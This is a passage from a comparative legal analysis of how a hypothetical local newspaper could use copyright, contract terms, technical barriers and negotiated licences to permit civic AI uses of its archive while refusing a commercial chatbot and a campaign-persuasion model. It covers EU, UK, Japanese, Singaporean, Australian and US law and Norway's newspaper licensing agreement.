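Google had argued that a publisher who leaves articles open on the web consents to their use in chatbots. The Advocate General rejected this. The same Google bots collect pages for search and for the chatbot, so a publisher who blocks them may lose its place in search results, as Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, reports. Staying open under those conditions proves very little about what the publisher wants. (Schrepel also doubts the opinion's premise that publishers can bargain from strength.)

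The dolphin answer seems to be a poor example of infringement, since most of it copied nothing. A chatbot that closely rewrites the *Courier*'s voting guide may infringe the paper's rights, but one that credits the *Courier* with a polling place it never printed probably doesn't, even though it does more harm to voters. Copyright gives a publisher no power to demand accuracy, though the publisher can demand it in a licence.

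Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for Google, which seems right about the chatbot's answers but wrong about training. Some scholars would have gone further in Google's favour. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training doesn't reproduce works, because a model encodes statistical patterns, and that summaries which paraphrase within very short extracts fall outside Article 15. The opinion, by contrast, treats training as involving copies, which is why it needs the exception.

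The Court has not ruled. It began deliberating on the day of the opinion, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. The Court could also take a broader view of mining. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), an appeal court in Budapest had already treated large-scale scraping and indexing as mining under Article 4. If the EU Court agreed, the exception would govern "virtually all automated reading of the open web", and a reservation might then apply to search engines as well as AI developers.

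If the judges follow the Advocate General, the *Courier* can refuse the consultancy's training with a machine-readable reservation. It can keep the commercial chatbot away from its articles with a real barrier, and can sue over answers that track its wording. It cannot stop the chatbot from reporting facts it obtained lawfully. None of these tests depends on whether the answer serves voters. Without a licence, a chatbot run by the election authority would have to meet the same standard on wording, though Article 15 might not apply to it. That article binds providers of "information society services", which EU law defines as services normally provided for payment. A free, tax-funded service may not count, in which case the authority would be bound only by the journalists' copyright.

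### Britain's narrow exception

British copyright law comes closest to the *Courier*'s wishes. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which Parliament added in 2014, allows anyone with lawful access to a work to analyse it computationally, but only for non-commercial research. As in Article 3, contract terms that forbid the analysis are unenforceable. Researchers infringe copyright if they use the copies they make for this analysis for any other purpose, or pass them to someone else without the owner's permission.

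The *Courier* therefore couldn't refuse the university, but it could license the authority and refuse the company and the consultancy. It wouldn't need to reserve its rights, because commercial mining requires permission by default.

The protection weakens once a model exists or the training happens abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store Getty's photographs. By that reasoning, the university could give the consultancy its model but not its copy of the archive. A British newspaper also has no equivalent of the press publishers' right, because the UK left the EU without adopting the 2019 directive.

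In December 2024 ministers proposed an exception closer to Article 4 that would allow commercial mining unless rightholders reserved their rights. The creative industries strongly opposed it, and only about 3 percent of those who answered the government's online questionnaire supported it. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it no longer had a preferred option. Unless Parliament legislates, section 29A remains the rule. This delay is good news for the *Courier*, since the new exception would have required it to declare, in the right format, a refusal that is now automatic.

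### Japan, Singapore and Australia

Japanese law also distinguishes uses by purpose. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act permits any necessary use of a work when the aim is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. Unlike reading an article, extracting statistical patterns from it does not count as enjoyment. The exception covers commercial training and has no opt-out.

In Japan, the university could mine the *Courier*, and the consultancy most likely could too. The consultancy's model would learn local grievances and turns of phrase, and copyright protects neither. The consultancy might lose Japan's exception if it wanted the model to reproduce the paper's sentences, because then it would also be using the articles for what they express.

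Japanese law treats retrieval less favourably. In 2024 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said the exception doesn't cover a system that copies articles in order to output their creative expression. Another provision, Article 47-5, allows only minor excerpts alongside search or analysis. In August 2025 three of the country's largest newspapers, the *Yomiuri*, the *Nikkei* and the *Asahi*, sued Perplexity over its answers. A Japanese *Courier* could therefore resist the chatbot but would have little power over the persuasion model. It would have nearly the opposite problem under the reading of European privacy law in which retrieval is easier to justify than training.

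Article 30-4 does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The agency's example is copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency thought the article might also not apply if a publisher blocks AI crawlers and seems likely to sell such a database later. A newspaper that turns its archive into a product may therefore regain some power to refuse, but it would have that power because it is a seller, and the power would apply to a university as much as to a consultancy.

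Singapore goes furthest in limiting what a publisher can refuse. Section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis, including commercial analysis, and the act's definition expressly includes using works to improve a computer program. Section 187 voids contract terms that exclude or restrict this permission. The *Courier* therefore cannot restrict copying for such analysis by writing "no political use" into a subscription agreement.

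The user still needs lawful access to the articles, and the statute gives bypassing a paywall as an example of unlawful access. Users may not use copies made under the exception for other purposes, or share them except to verify results or for joint research. A publisher can thus decide who gets access and what to charge, but has very little control over what subscribers then analyse. It's less clear whether section 244 covers retrieval. Looking up an article and extracting a fact resembles analysis, but showing a reader the article's wording goes beyond it.

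Australia has no copyright exception for data mining, so training on the *Courier* there would need a licence unless one of the law's narrow allowances for purposes such as study, criticism or news reporting applied. In October 2025 the government ruled out a general mining exception and turned to other options, including paid collective licensing. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reported growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal there. Under a voluntary collective scheme the *Courier* could stay out or withhold certain uses, but under a compulsory one it would be paid for the consultancy's use and could not refuse it.

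### Fair use and the purpose of a copy

In the United States, judges decide whether text and data mining is fair use by weighing four factors in section 107 of the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. The law has no list of permitted kinds of mining. Purpose matters a great deal, because the statute contrasts commercial uses with nonprofit educational ones. But a judge assesses purpose after the copying has happened and isn't bound by the publisher's list of acceptable purposes.

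Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, courts have looked closely at whether a new use shares the purpose of the original. The foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, to a magazine for a story about Prince. Goldsmith's photograph served the same purpose, and this counted against fair use. The Court ruled only on that licence and left open whether other uses of the portrait, such as display in a museum, might be fair. American law can therefore allow one use of a work and forbid another, much as a purpose limit does.

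Applied to the four requests, though, this approach comes close to turning the *Courier*'s preferences upside down. The election authority wants the articles for the same reason the paper published them, which is to inform residents. Its use has the weakest claim to a new purpose. Good intentions may not save it either. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the Internet Archive, a non-profit that lent scanned books free of charge, because the scans served the same purpose as the originals. The authority can simply take the licence that the *Courier* wants to give. A volunteer group that never asked would be more exposed. (State agencies are a special case, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that authors generally can't sue states for copyright damages. Counties don't share that immunity.)

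The consultancy can argue that a model of local grievances is nothing like a newspaper. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, Judge William Alsup called training on books "exceedingly transformative" and ruled it fair use, though he did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies. Using a work in political argument can also help a defendant. In 1978 a New Hampshire court ruled that a candidate's supporters could use part of a rival's campaign song in their own advertisement, partly because the use was political. The *Courier* sees campaign persuasion as the purpose furthest from its own, but a court may well count that difference in the consultancy's favour.

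The university also has a good fair use claim. Section 107 lists research among its examples, and sorting articles by topic does not replace them for any reader.

The fourth factor, where their licensing deals matter, could help the publishers more. A lost licence fee counts as market harm only if the owner had a right to the fee, which is what the court has to decide. Judges have dealt with this circularity in different ways. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house. The court counted only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In 2025 three trial judges split over AI training. Alsup, and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, refused to count lost fees for training licences. Stephanos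 Bibas counted a potential market for training data when he ruled for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a legal-search company.

Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm. But he thought that AI-written text could flood the market and that developers might often lose if plaintiffs brought better evidence. The U.S. Copyright Office also accepted this market dilution theory in its 2025 report, and it agreed with Bibas that lost licensing fees count as market harm where licensing markets exist or are likely to develop. News publishers are better placed than most to argue lost fees, since they have signed about a hundred AI deals and the Manhattan case is in the circuit where the Texaco ruling binds trial judges.

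A publisher that refuses to license its work for a purpose altogether earns no fees from that purpose, so it cannot show lost fees. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1994, in a case about a parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", that there is no protected market for criticism because few authors would license attacks on their own work. The consultancy might argue something similar about campaign tools. The *Courier* could reply by citing a 1998 case in which a New York appeals court ruled against the publisher of an unauthorised *Seinfeld* trivia book. The show's owner had little interest in selling such books, but the judges thought copyright should respect an owner's decision to stay out of a market. Under the fourth factor, a publisher that refuses a use because of its purpose can therefore still win, but its refusal is harder to support with evidence than a refusal over price.

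The same arguments are now before Judge Stein. According to PayAuthors, the *New York Times*, the *Daily News* and other publishers argue in a brief of 23 October 2026 against OpenAI and Microsoft that training and retrieval both share the original articles' purpose of delivering news to readers. They add that the companies had no justification for copying news, since the companies' own experts conceded that the models could generalise without it. The publishers also say that the companies must disprove market harm, and that copyright is not an "opt out" system. They deny giving an implied licence, and point to their terms of use, their bot blocking and the lawsuits themselves. Google failed with a similar argument before the Advocate General.

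Stein had not ruled when the publishers filed their brief, and was still accepting outside briefs two weeks later. He could treat training and retrieval differently, since a judge who finds training transformative may still see a chatbot's news summary as a substitute for the article. American copyright law would then let publishers restrict AI use by technique, as European law does. They would still have to write any limit by social purpose into contracts, and federal copyright law sometimes displaces contract claims.

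In the table, "refuse" means that copyright law would support the refusal if the copying took place in that country. Each column heading states what the *Courier* wants.

| Country | Authority's assistant (accept) | University study (accept) | Commercial chatbot (refuse) | Consultancy's model (refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Can license | Cannot refuse | Can refuse access and close rewording, but not use of facts, if the Court follows the opinion | Can refuse with a valid reservation |
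| UK | Can license | Cannot refuse | Can refuse copying | Can refuse copying |
| Japan | Can license | Usually cannot refuse | Can refuse more than minor excerpts | Usually cannot refuse |
| Singapore | Can license | Cannot refuse after lawful access | Unsettled | Cannot refuse after lawful access |
| Australia | Can license | Can mostly refuse | Can refuse copying | Can refuse copying |
| US | Can license | Probably cannot refuse | Depends on pending cases | Depends on pending cases |

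## Court rulings on contract terms and website notices

Suppose the *Courier* adds a term to its website that lets anyone use its election coverage to inform voters but forbids using it to write campaign messages, and the consultancy breaks that term. The paper could sue for breach of contract in the United States. It would have to prove that the consultancy agreed to the term and then broke it, and it would need a remedy worth more than the lawsuit costs. The claim could also fail because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that protect essentially the same rights.

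### Agreement and breach

A signature establishes that someone agreed to a contract. Terms behind a link at the foot of a web page, which lawyers call browsewrap, usually don't bind visitors, because visitors do nothing to accept them. The exception is a visitor who actually knew the terms, as Levi, Epstein and Feirman explain in *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case*. A company whose business is scraping websites will struggle to deny that it knew them, and a publisher can remove any doubt by writing to the company about its terms.

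A 2004 ruling comes close to what the *Courier* wants. Register.com, which sold internet domain names, had to let the public look up its customers' contact details. Its terms, which appeared with every answer, forbade using the details for mass marketing. Verio, a rival seller of web services, used a robot to collect new customers' details every day, and its sales staff then contacted those customers. Verio objected that it saw the terms only after it had received each answer. The federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against Verio because it kept coming back and admitted that it knew the terms. The court enforced the limit on use even though the details were facts open to everyone.

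Proving a breach depends heavily on wording. Meta lost to the scraping company Bright Data in January 2024 because its terms governed "use" of Facebook and Instagram, and the judge ruled that collecting public pages without logging in was not use. Rub, a law professor, suggests in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* that tighter drafting would have fixed this. The *Courier*'s phrase "inform voters" is harder to fix. The consultancy's message about a moved polling place does inform voters, and courts tend to read unclear standard terms against whoever wrote them. A ban on "messages that a candidate, party or campaign group pays for" would cover less, but the *Courier* could prove a breach.

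The publisher would also need evidence of a breach. A commercial chatbot often links to its sources, so one may be visible on screen. But a fine-tuned model sits on the consultancy's own computers, and its messages might not contain any sentences from the archive. A signed licence can require the user to keep logs and allow inspections. The same requirement in a website's terms would be hard to enforce against a visitor the publisher can't identify.

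### Conditions and covenants

Lawyers distinguish a condition, which limits the permission itself, from a covenant, which is a promise made alongside it. Anyone who breaks a condition is copying without permission and may be infringing copyright, while someone who breaks a covenant has broken a promise but still has permission. Here is the same civic-use clause drafted first as a condition and then as a covenant.

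> The *Courier* permits the authority to copy its election coverage, provided that the authority copies it only to answer residents' questions about voting.

> The *Courier* permits the authority to copy its election coverage. The authority promises to use the coverage only to answer residents' questions about voting.

Suppose an official then uses 1,000 of the articles to fine-tune a model for a political party. Under the covenant, the newspaper can claim the money it lost. It probably lost almost nothing, because it gave the licence away and would never have sold one to a party. A judge might order the authority to stop, but courts usually prefer to award money for a broken contract.

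Under the condition, the paper can sue for infringement. If it registered its copyrights in time, it can ask for statutory damages, which require no proof of loss and normally run from $750 to $30,000 per work. The minimum would be $750,000 if each article counts as a work, or $37,500 if the court counts each weekly issue as one work and the articles came from 50 issues. PayAuthors reports that the news publishers suing OpenAI in Manhattan argue for counting by article.

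The leading case on licence conditions is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Robert Jacobsen led a group that wrote free software for controlling model trains. Its licence allowed copying and modification "provided that" users identified their changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and copyright notices. The trial judge thought Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract, which would have been nearly worthless for software that cost nothing. In 2008, a federal appeals court disagreed, partly because California courts normally read "provided that" as creating a condition. When the case went back, the trial judge still refused an immediate injunction because Jacobsen had offered no evidence of actual harm.

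Putting "provided that" before a rule doesn't always work either. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while the player was away. Blizzard, the game's maker, banned such programs in its terms and argued that players who ran Glider lost their licence, and so infringed copyright whenever their computers copied the game into memory. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the ban was a covenant, and that breaking a licence infringes copyright only if the breach involves something copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement.

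The *Courier*'s condition therefore has to attach to copying. Training a persuasion model requires new copies, so the condition above would cover it. If the official only read the articles in the authority's database and wrote a leaflet from the facts, there might be no new copy for the condition to cover. The covenant would still apply, because it restricts use of any kind. It would also apply to copying that is fair use, which needs no licence. The *Courier* would do best to put both clauses in the contract, because they fail in different situations.

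### When copyright law displaces a contract

Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim that concerns the kind of work copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one copyright grants. A claim survives if it depends on an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright infringement claim. American courts disagree on whether a broken promise counts as such an element.

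In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that limited how a buyer could use data. ProCD sold telephone listings on CD-ROM, and its consumer version was licensed for non-commercial use only. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and sold access to the listings online. The court assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings, but still held Zeidenberg to the licence. It reasoned that copyright is a right against the whole world, while a contract affects only its parties and "strangers may do as they please". In 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by Genius, a lyrics website, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. The court treated the claim as essentially a copyright claim.

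*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) considerably weakened the position of publishers that rely on standard website terms. X forbade scraping for any purpose without its consent, and Bright Data scraped public posts and sold them. Judge Alsup, who ruled for Anthropic on training a year later, dismissed X's claims. He applied conflict preemption, a broader doctrine that bars enforcement of contracts that undermine federal copyright policy, whether or not they resemble a copyright. He thought X was building a "private copyright system". X didn't own its users' posts, so enforcing the ban would have given it a power to exclude others that copyright law had left with the users. The ban also prevented fair use and restricted the copying of posts too short for copyright protection.

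Judge Trina Thompson, of the same federal district court in California, reached a different result in *Reddit v. Anthropic*. Reddit, a discussion site, sued in state court in June 2025 for breach of contract and on four other state-law claims, alleging that Anthropic had scraped its users' posts to train the chatbot Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Thompson sent it back to state court. She accepted that posts are the kind of work copyright covers, but found that every claim had an element that a copyright claim lacks. According to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026), she traced the claims to "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access", among other things.

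The word "purpose" in that sentence matters a great deal to the *Courier*, and two law firms have stressed different parts of her reasoning. Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) reports that a ban on scraping for commercial use was enough by itself to set Reddit's contract apart from copyright. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) emphasises the rules on methods of access and the protection of Reddit's servers. If Crowell & Moring are right, a purpose limit could survive preemption on its own. But if the ruling depended on access methods and server protection, a term such as "no campaign use" would be much weaker against a crawler that follows the site's access rules and never slows it down.

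A remand order, which sends a case back to state court, decides only where the parties will argue. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that Judge Thompson had only Reddit's allegations but wrote as though she had found facts, such as that the user agreement bound Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". The rules also favoured Reddit, because a federal court must reject a case if there is any doubt about its jurisdiction. The order left conflict preemption for the state court, since a defence to a state claim doesn't by itself make it a federal case.

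Anthropic raised that defence in June 2026, when it asked the state court to dismiss the suit. It argued that Reddit was asserting rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those in the Copyright Act (MLex, *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues*, 2026). Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). He seemed receptive to Reddit's point about its users' privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule (Miller, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, 2026).

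A newspaper usually owns what its staff write, which removes one of Alsup's objections. Levi and colleagues think he might have decided differently if X had owned the posts. But I doubt ownership would help the *Courier* as much as it seems to, because an owner can already sue for infringement. The *Courier* needs the contract to cover what copyright doesn't, namely bare facts and fair use, and Alsup's other two objections were about those.

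Rub admires the ruling but offers the *Courier* two ways around it. He thinks a negotiated contract should resist preemption much better than standard terms because the parties actually chose it, so the *Courier*'s licence with the election authority looks fairly safe. He also considers which interest a contract protects. X was willing to sell the same data, which suggested that it mainly wanted payment, the interest copyright already serves. A newspaper that refuses to license its content for campaign work at any price can more easily argue that it is protecting a different interest, though the same refusal makes lost fees harder to prove under fair use. Rub doubts that Alsup's ruling will settle the question, and notes that LinkedIn eventually beat the scraping company hiQ by enforcing its user agreement.

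Claims not based on an agreement have mostly done worse. Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, CNET and dozens of other sites, argued that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles without paying. Judge Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025 because the articles were literary works and copyright already provides a right to be paid when somebody copies them, as Barry Sookman's blog explains. Another New York court dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment claim against Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that sells scraping tools. It held that getting round technical barriers did not make the claim different in kind from a copyright claim (Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026)), although Thompson had thought that it did.

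### Signs and locks

Ziff Davis also relied on its robots.txt file. It alleged that OpenAI violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) because its crawler, GPTBot, ignored the file. The DMCA forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Under the statute, such a measure must require some information, process or treatment to gain access. Stein compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". A crawler can read the page by ignoring the request.

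Ziff Davis then sought to amend its claim with stronger allegations, saying that OpenAI had encouraged publishers to use robots.txt and later reconfigured GPTBot to ignore the file after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, assumed all this was true and still refused the amendment three days after the first ruling. The file was still only a request, because it has an effect only if the bot's maker chooses to obey it.

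The ruling covers only that part of the DMCA. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the ruling doesn't settle whether ignoring the file could be trespass, though scrapers will cite it. A company's promises may matter more than the file. Reddit alleged that Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring it, and Thompson counted that allegation among the extra elements in the unfair competition claim.

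A barrier that actually stops bots gets more legal protection. Perplexity allegedly used SerpApi's tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results, bypassing a Google system that uses puzzles to keep bots out. The defendants argued that the system controlled nothing, since any human could read the same results. The judge compared it to a door that recognises residents' faces and opens only for them, and let most of the DMCA claims proceed, but dismissed one because the system controls who gets in, not what they do with the content afterwards.

 

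A login has the same weakness for the *Courier*'s purposes. A login with a box to tick gives the paper proof of agreement and a real barrier, and the form can ask users why they want the articles, but it can't tell whether they answer truthfully. Some paywalls are weaker barriers because the site sends the whole article and then hides it with a script. A crawler that never runs the script receives the full text, so by Stein's reasoning a court might well treat such a paywall like a sign on a lawn, which asks people to keep off but doesn't stop them.

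Paywalls are also an issue in the *New York Times* case. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that filings the court unsealed on 17 September 2026 raise questions about OpenAI's access to paywalled articles. Alan Chapell, a privacy consultant, thought the company would have a more serious problem if there were evidence that it had deliberately circumvented paywalls. The filings contain better-documented material on lost readers. *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) describes employees of OpenAI and Microsoft privately warning that their products could replace journalism.

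The DMCA also protects notices attached to a work, including its terms of use. A line under each article limiting the purposes it may be used for probably qualifies. Removing the line is unlawful if the remover knows, or has reason to know, that this will help someone infringe copyright. Stein let Ziff Davis's claims about removed copyright information go ahead in December 2025. He dismissed further claims in the Ziff Davis and *Times* cases on 6 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. In October, however, the publishers were still arguing that OpenAI had designed its text-extraction software to strip such information.

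### People who never signed

Under the rule of privity, a contract binds only the parties who made it. Suppose the university promises the *Courier* that it will use its topic-sorting model only for research, then posts the model online, and the consultancy downloads it. The paper can sue the university but has no contract with the consultancy. The same problem arises if the election authority hires a technology company to build its assistant and only the authority has signed the licence. In that case, the paper can solve the problem by requiring the company to sign as well.

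Copyright applies even to people who never agreed to the licence. If the university passed on the articles themselves, the consultancy would be copying them without a licence and would need a defence such as fair use. If the university passed on only the model, the newspaper would have to show that the weights contain its articles. A licence can require the university to impose the same terms on everyone who downloads the model, but those terms bind only the people who accept them.

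American law also lets a party sue an outsider who deliberately disrupts its contract. Blizzard brought such a claim against Glider's maker over Blizzard's contracts with its players, and the appeals court held that copyright law did not displace it. Reddit says that Anthropic interfered with its privacy commitments to users. A claim against the consultancy would be harder to win, because it would require that the consultancy knew about the university's promise and helped to break it. Downloading a model that the university had already made public probably isn't enough.

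The court in *ProCD* also relied on privity, enforcing the licence because it bound only the parties and left strangers free. Website terms that claim to bind every visitor lack that justification and begin to resemble the private copyright system that worried Judge Alsup.

### Ryanair and the unprotected database

In European law, a contract term stands unless a particular statute voids it, as the 2019 directive does for bans on text and data mining for research. There is no general doctrine like conflict preemption. The main case is *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation ran a price-comparison website and took flight data from Ryanair's site, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that forbade automated extraction for commercial purposes. The Dutch courts found that neither copyright nor the EU's separate database right protected the data.

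PR Aviation relied on the EU's database directive, which gives lawful users some rights that no contract can remove. The Court of Justice held that those rights exist only for databases that the directive protects. The directive did not protect Ryanair's data, so it did not stop Ryanair from restricting the data's use by contract, subject to national law.

Oddly, the *Courier* has more freedom to set contract terms if its table of polling places qualifies for no protection. It may then write "no campaign use" into its subscription terms and enforce that term against subscribers. If the table qualifies for the database right, the paper cannot stop a subscriber from extracting insubstantial parts of it for any purpose. A paper in Europe can therefore restrict the use of bare election facts by contract more securely than a paper in California, though the contract still doesn't bind a stranger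 who copies the table from a subscriber.

### The chatbot and the consultancy

The *Courier* could first send the company behind the commercial chatbot a letter quoting the paper's terms, so the company could hardly claim it didn't know them. In California the outcome would then depend on whether the judge preferred Alsup's reasoning or Thompson's, and in New York the Genius ruling would count against the paper. Loss would be easier to show than in most contract cases. Davies and Guaglione report that, in Microsoft's own records, click-through rates to the *Times* and the *Daily News* were 83 to 93 percent lower from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search. Requiring a login would strengthen the case, since the company would have to accept the terms or bypass the login.

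The consultancy would more likely subscribe. The *Courier* would then have a clear agreement but might never discover the breach, and if a court ruled the fine-tuning fair use, the paper would have only its contract claim. It would also have to choose carefully which losses to claim. X once sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts for critical reports, over the advertisers who left as a result. In March 2024 a judge rejected the contract claim, partly because nobody could have foreseen those losses when X's terms took effect in 2019, and partly because he considered it in effect a defamation claim that conflicted with the First Amendment. A newspaper that claimed damages for what the consultancy told voters would risk the same result. It would be safer to claim a sum for the copying that the subscriber had agreed to in advance, although courts enforce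 such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss.

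## Signed licences that restrict how news may be used

A negotiated contract looks like the *Courier*'s safest way to enforce a purpose limit. Publishers and AI developers have signed enough of these contracts to show which limits publishers ask for and which developers accept. Two public projects, one Norwegian and one Dutch, have published much of what they agreed with newspapers. Commercial deals are harder to study because most of what outsiders know about them comes from press releases and leaks.

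### Norway's agreement with its newspapers

On 19 December 2025 the National Library of Norway signed a contract with Kopinor, a collecting society that licenses works on behalf of many copyright holders and shares out the fees. The *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* names 23 organisations on Kopinor's side, including the association of media businesses, the journalists' union and the editors' association.

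The Norwegian government wants language models that reflect Norwegian and Sámi language and culture, and the library's research project Mímir had already measured what copyrighted texts add to a model. The agreement lets the library train models on newspapers, maintain them and share them with the public. Its stated purpose includes "public and private service development", so companies were among the intended users. The project is civic in that a public institution builds the models for everybody, but the contract doesn't limit them to civic uses.

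The limits concern the material more than the purpose. The permission covers only text and excludes magazines and the specialised press. The library may not pass the articles to outsiders unless the copyright holders agree, although Norwegian universities may train research models on them where the library has legal authority to share them. For the most part, then, only the models leave the library. A consultancy that wanted a clean, searchable archive would have to ask the newspapers.

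The timing clause covers publications "up to one year from the date of publication", which could almost be read as meaning articles less than a year old. But on its website the National Library of Norway takes the date to be that of the model's release, and describes the rule as a rolling cutoff. On that reading, a model released just before Norway's local elections in September 2027 could be trained on newspapers printed until September 2026, so its training data would not cover the campaign. A voter assistant would need to retrieve current articles, which the agreement doesn't cover. The delay protects the newest journalism, which is the easiest to sell, and an auditor could check compliance by looking at the dates in the dataset.

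The contract also forbids the library from training or distributing specialised models "capable of delivering media and news services". A specialised model is one trained further for a particular service. The general models the library releases may well be able to summarise the news too, so the publishers also needed a rule for the people who download them.

Kopinor receives 45 million Norwegian kroner (roughly $4.5 million) for 2026, and the sum rises with consumer prices after that. Neither side can end the agreement by ordinary notice before 1 January 2028, so the copyright holders can normally expect at least 90 million kroner, whether or not anybody uses the models. Under extended collective licensing, Norwegian law also lets an approved organisation license works by people it doesn't represent. If the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor for this, the library can use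 those people's articles as well.

A newspaper can withdraw at any time, but only from future training. Copyright holders can also send the library a list, updated every three months, of articles to delete for reasons such as defamation or privacy. Deleting an article from the dataset doesn't change models already trained on it, and ending the whole agreement doesn't affect models the library has already trained and shared. If so many newspapers withdraw that the remaining texts are no longer representative, the library can ask to renegotiate or leave.

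The parties begin the contract by complaining that technology giants have built AI largely through "unlawful use of copyrighted works". Yet the library may build on somebody else's model, and the agreement expressly doesn't cover what that model had already learned. A Norwegian model may therefore have been trained on both licensed newspapers and scraped text that nobody licensed.

### The licence that travels with the Norwegian models

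The agreement also settles the terms on which the library gives the models away. They are in the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026), which the library adapted from Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell software. The library added four restrictions on use:

- Users must comply with applicable law.
- They must not use the model to recreate its training material intentionally, whether that material is copyrighted or personal data.
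- They must not use the names of the library, or of the creators and publishers of the training data, to promote their own products without written permission.
- They must not provide services to end users "whose primary purpose" is to summarise, restate, copy or otherwise replace access to the licensed newspapers, unless they have a separate agreement with the copyright holders.

Publishers covered by the agreement are exempt from the ban on replacement services as long as they haven't withdrawn their content. A Norwegian *Courier* could therefore offer its own news chatbot on a model trained on its rivals' articles, which gives it a commercial reason to keep its content in.

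According to the National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026), the ban is aimed at businesses whose summaries, restatements or copies mean readers no longer need to visit the newspaper. It covers only services that deal with end users and whose main purpose is to replace the press.

The library doesn't call the licence open source, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, doesn't accept licences that restrict fields of use. The library says the main obstacles are the bans on recreating training material and on replacing the newspapers. It still considers the licence "commercially friendly", and the licence explicitly allows users to sell the model and products based on it.

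So the licence doesn't separate civic from commercial users. Suppose the *Courier* were Norwegian and its archive were in the library's model. The election authority could use the model for its voter assistant, and the university could use it for the turnout study. The commercial chatbot could use it too, because a general chatbot answers questions about cooking and tax as well as news, so its main purpose isn't to replace newspapers. The consultancy could fine-tune it to write campaign messages, since campaign leaflets don't replace newspapers either.

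A civic service is more likely than the consultancy to break the rule. Volunteers who used the model to give blind residents free summaries of local papers' election coverage would be offering a service that mainly restates press publications, so they would need permission from each copyright holder, though the *Courier* would presumably grant it. The licence is meant to protect newspapers from being replaced, not to protect voters.

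This aim is also easier to police. A publisher will probably notice a service that summarises the news, because the service has to advertise for readers, whereas the consultancy has good reason to keep quiet about how it wrote its messages.

Anyone who distributes the model must give recipients a copy of the licence and make the use restrictions a condition of any further agreement, so that the restrictions reach later users. The licence defines derived models broadly, covering both fine-tuned versions and new models trained on the first one's output to perform similarly. As written, this closes the loophole that worried Hutiri and colleagues. The restrictions also apply to the model's output, and offering the model as a hosted service counts as distribution.

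In the *Courier*'s earlier difficulty with the university, the paper had no contract with the consultancy, which had downloaded a model from somebody else. The Norwegian arrangement partly solves this problem. The library holds the licence and has promised Kopinor that it will look for breaches, warn offenders and terminate the licences of those who carry on. Copyright holders may also pursue offenders themselves, using documents from the library.

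But the licence doesn't require users to register, keep logs or accept inspections, so the library has to find breaches from the outside. If a distributor removes the licence, the next recipient won't know about it and arguably hasn't accepted its terms. When the licence is terminated, a user must stop using the model, but the files remain on their computer. If the library built its model from an existing one, the user can also keep using the original under its own licence.

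### GPT-NL and the Dutch publishers

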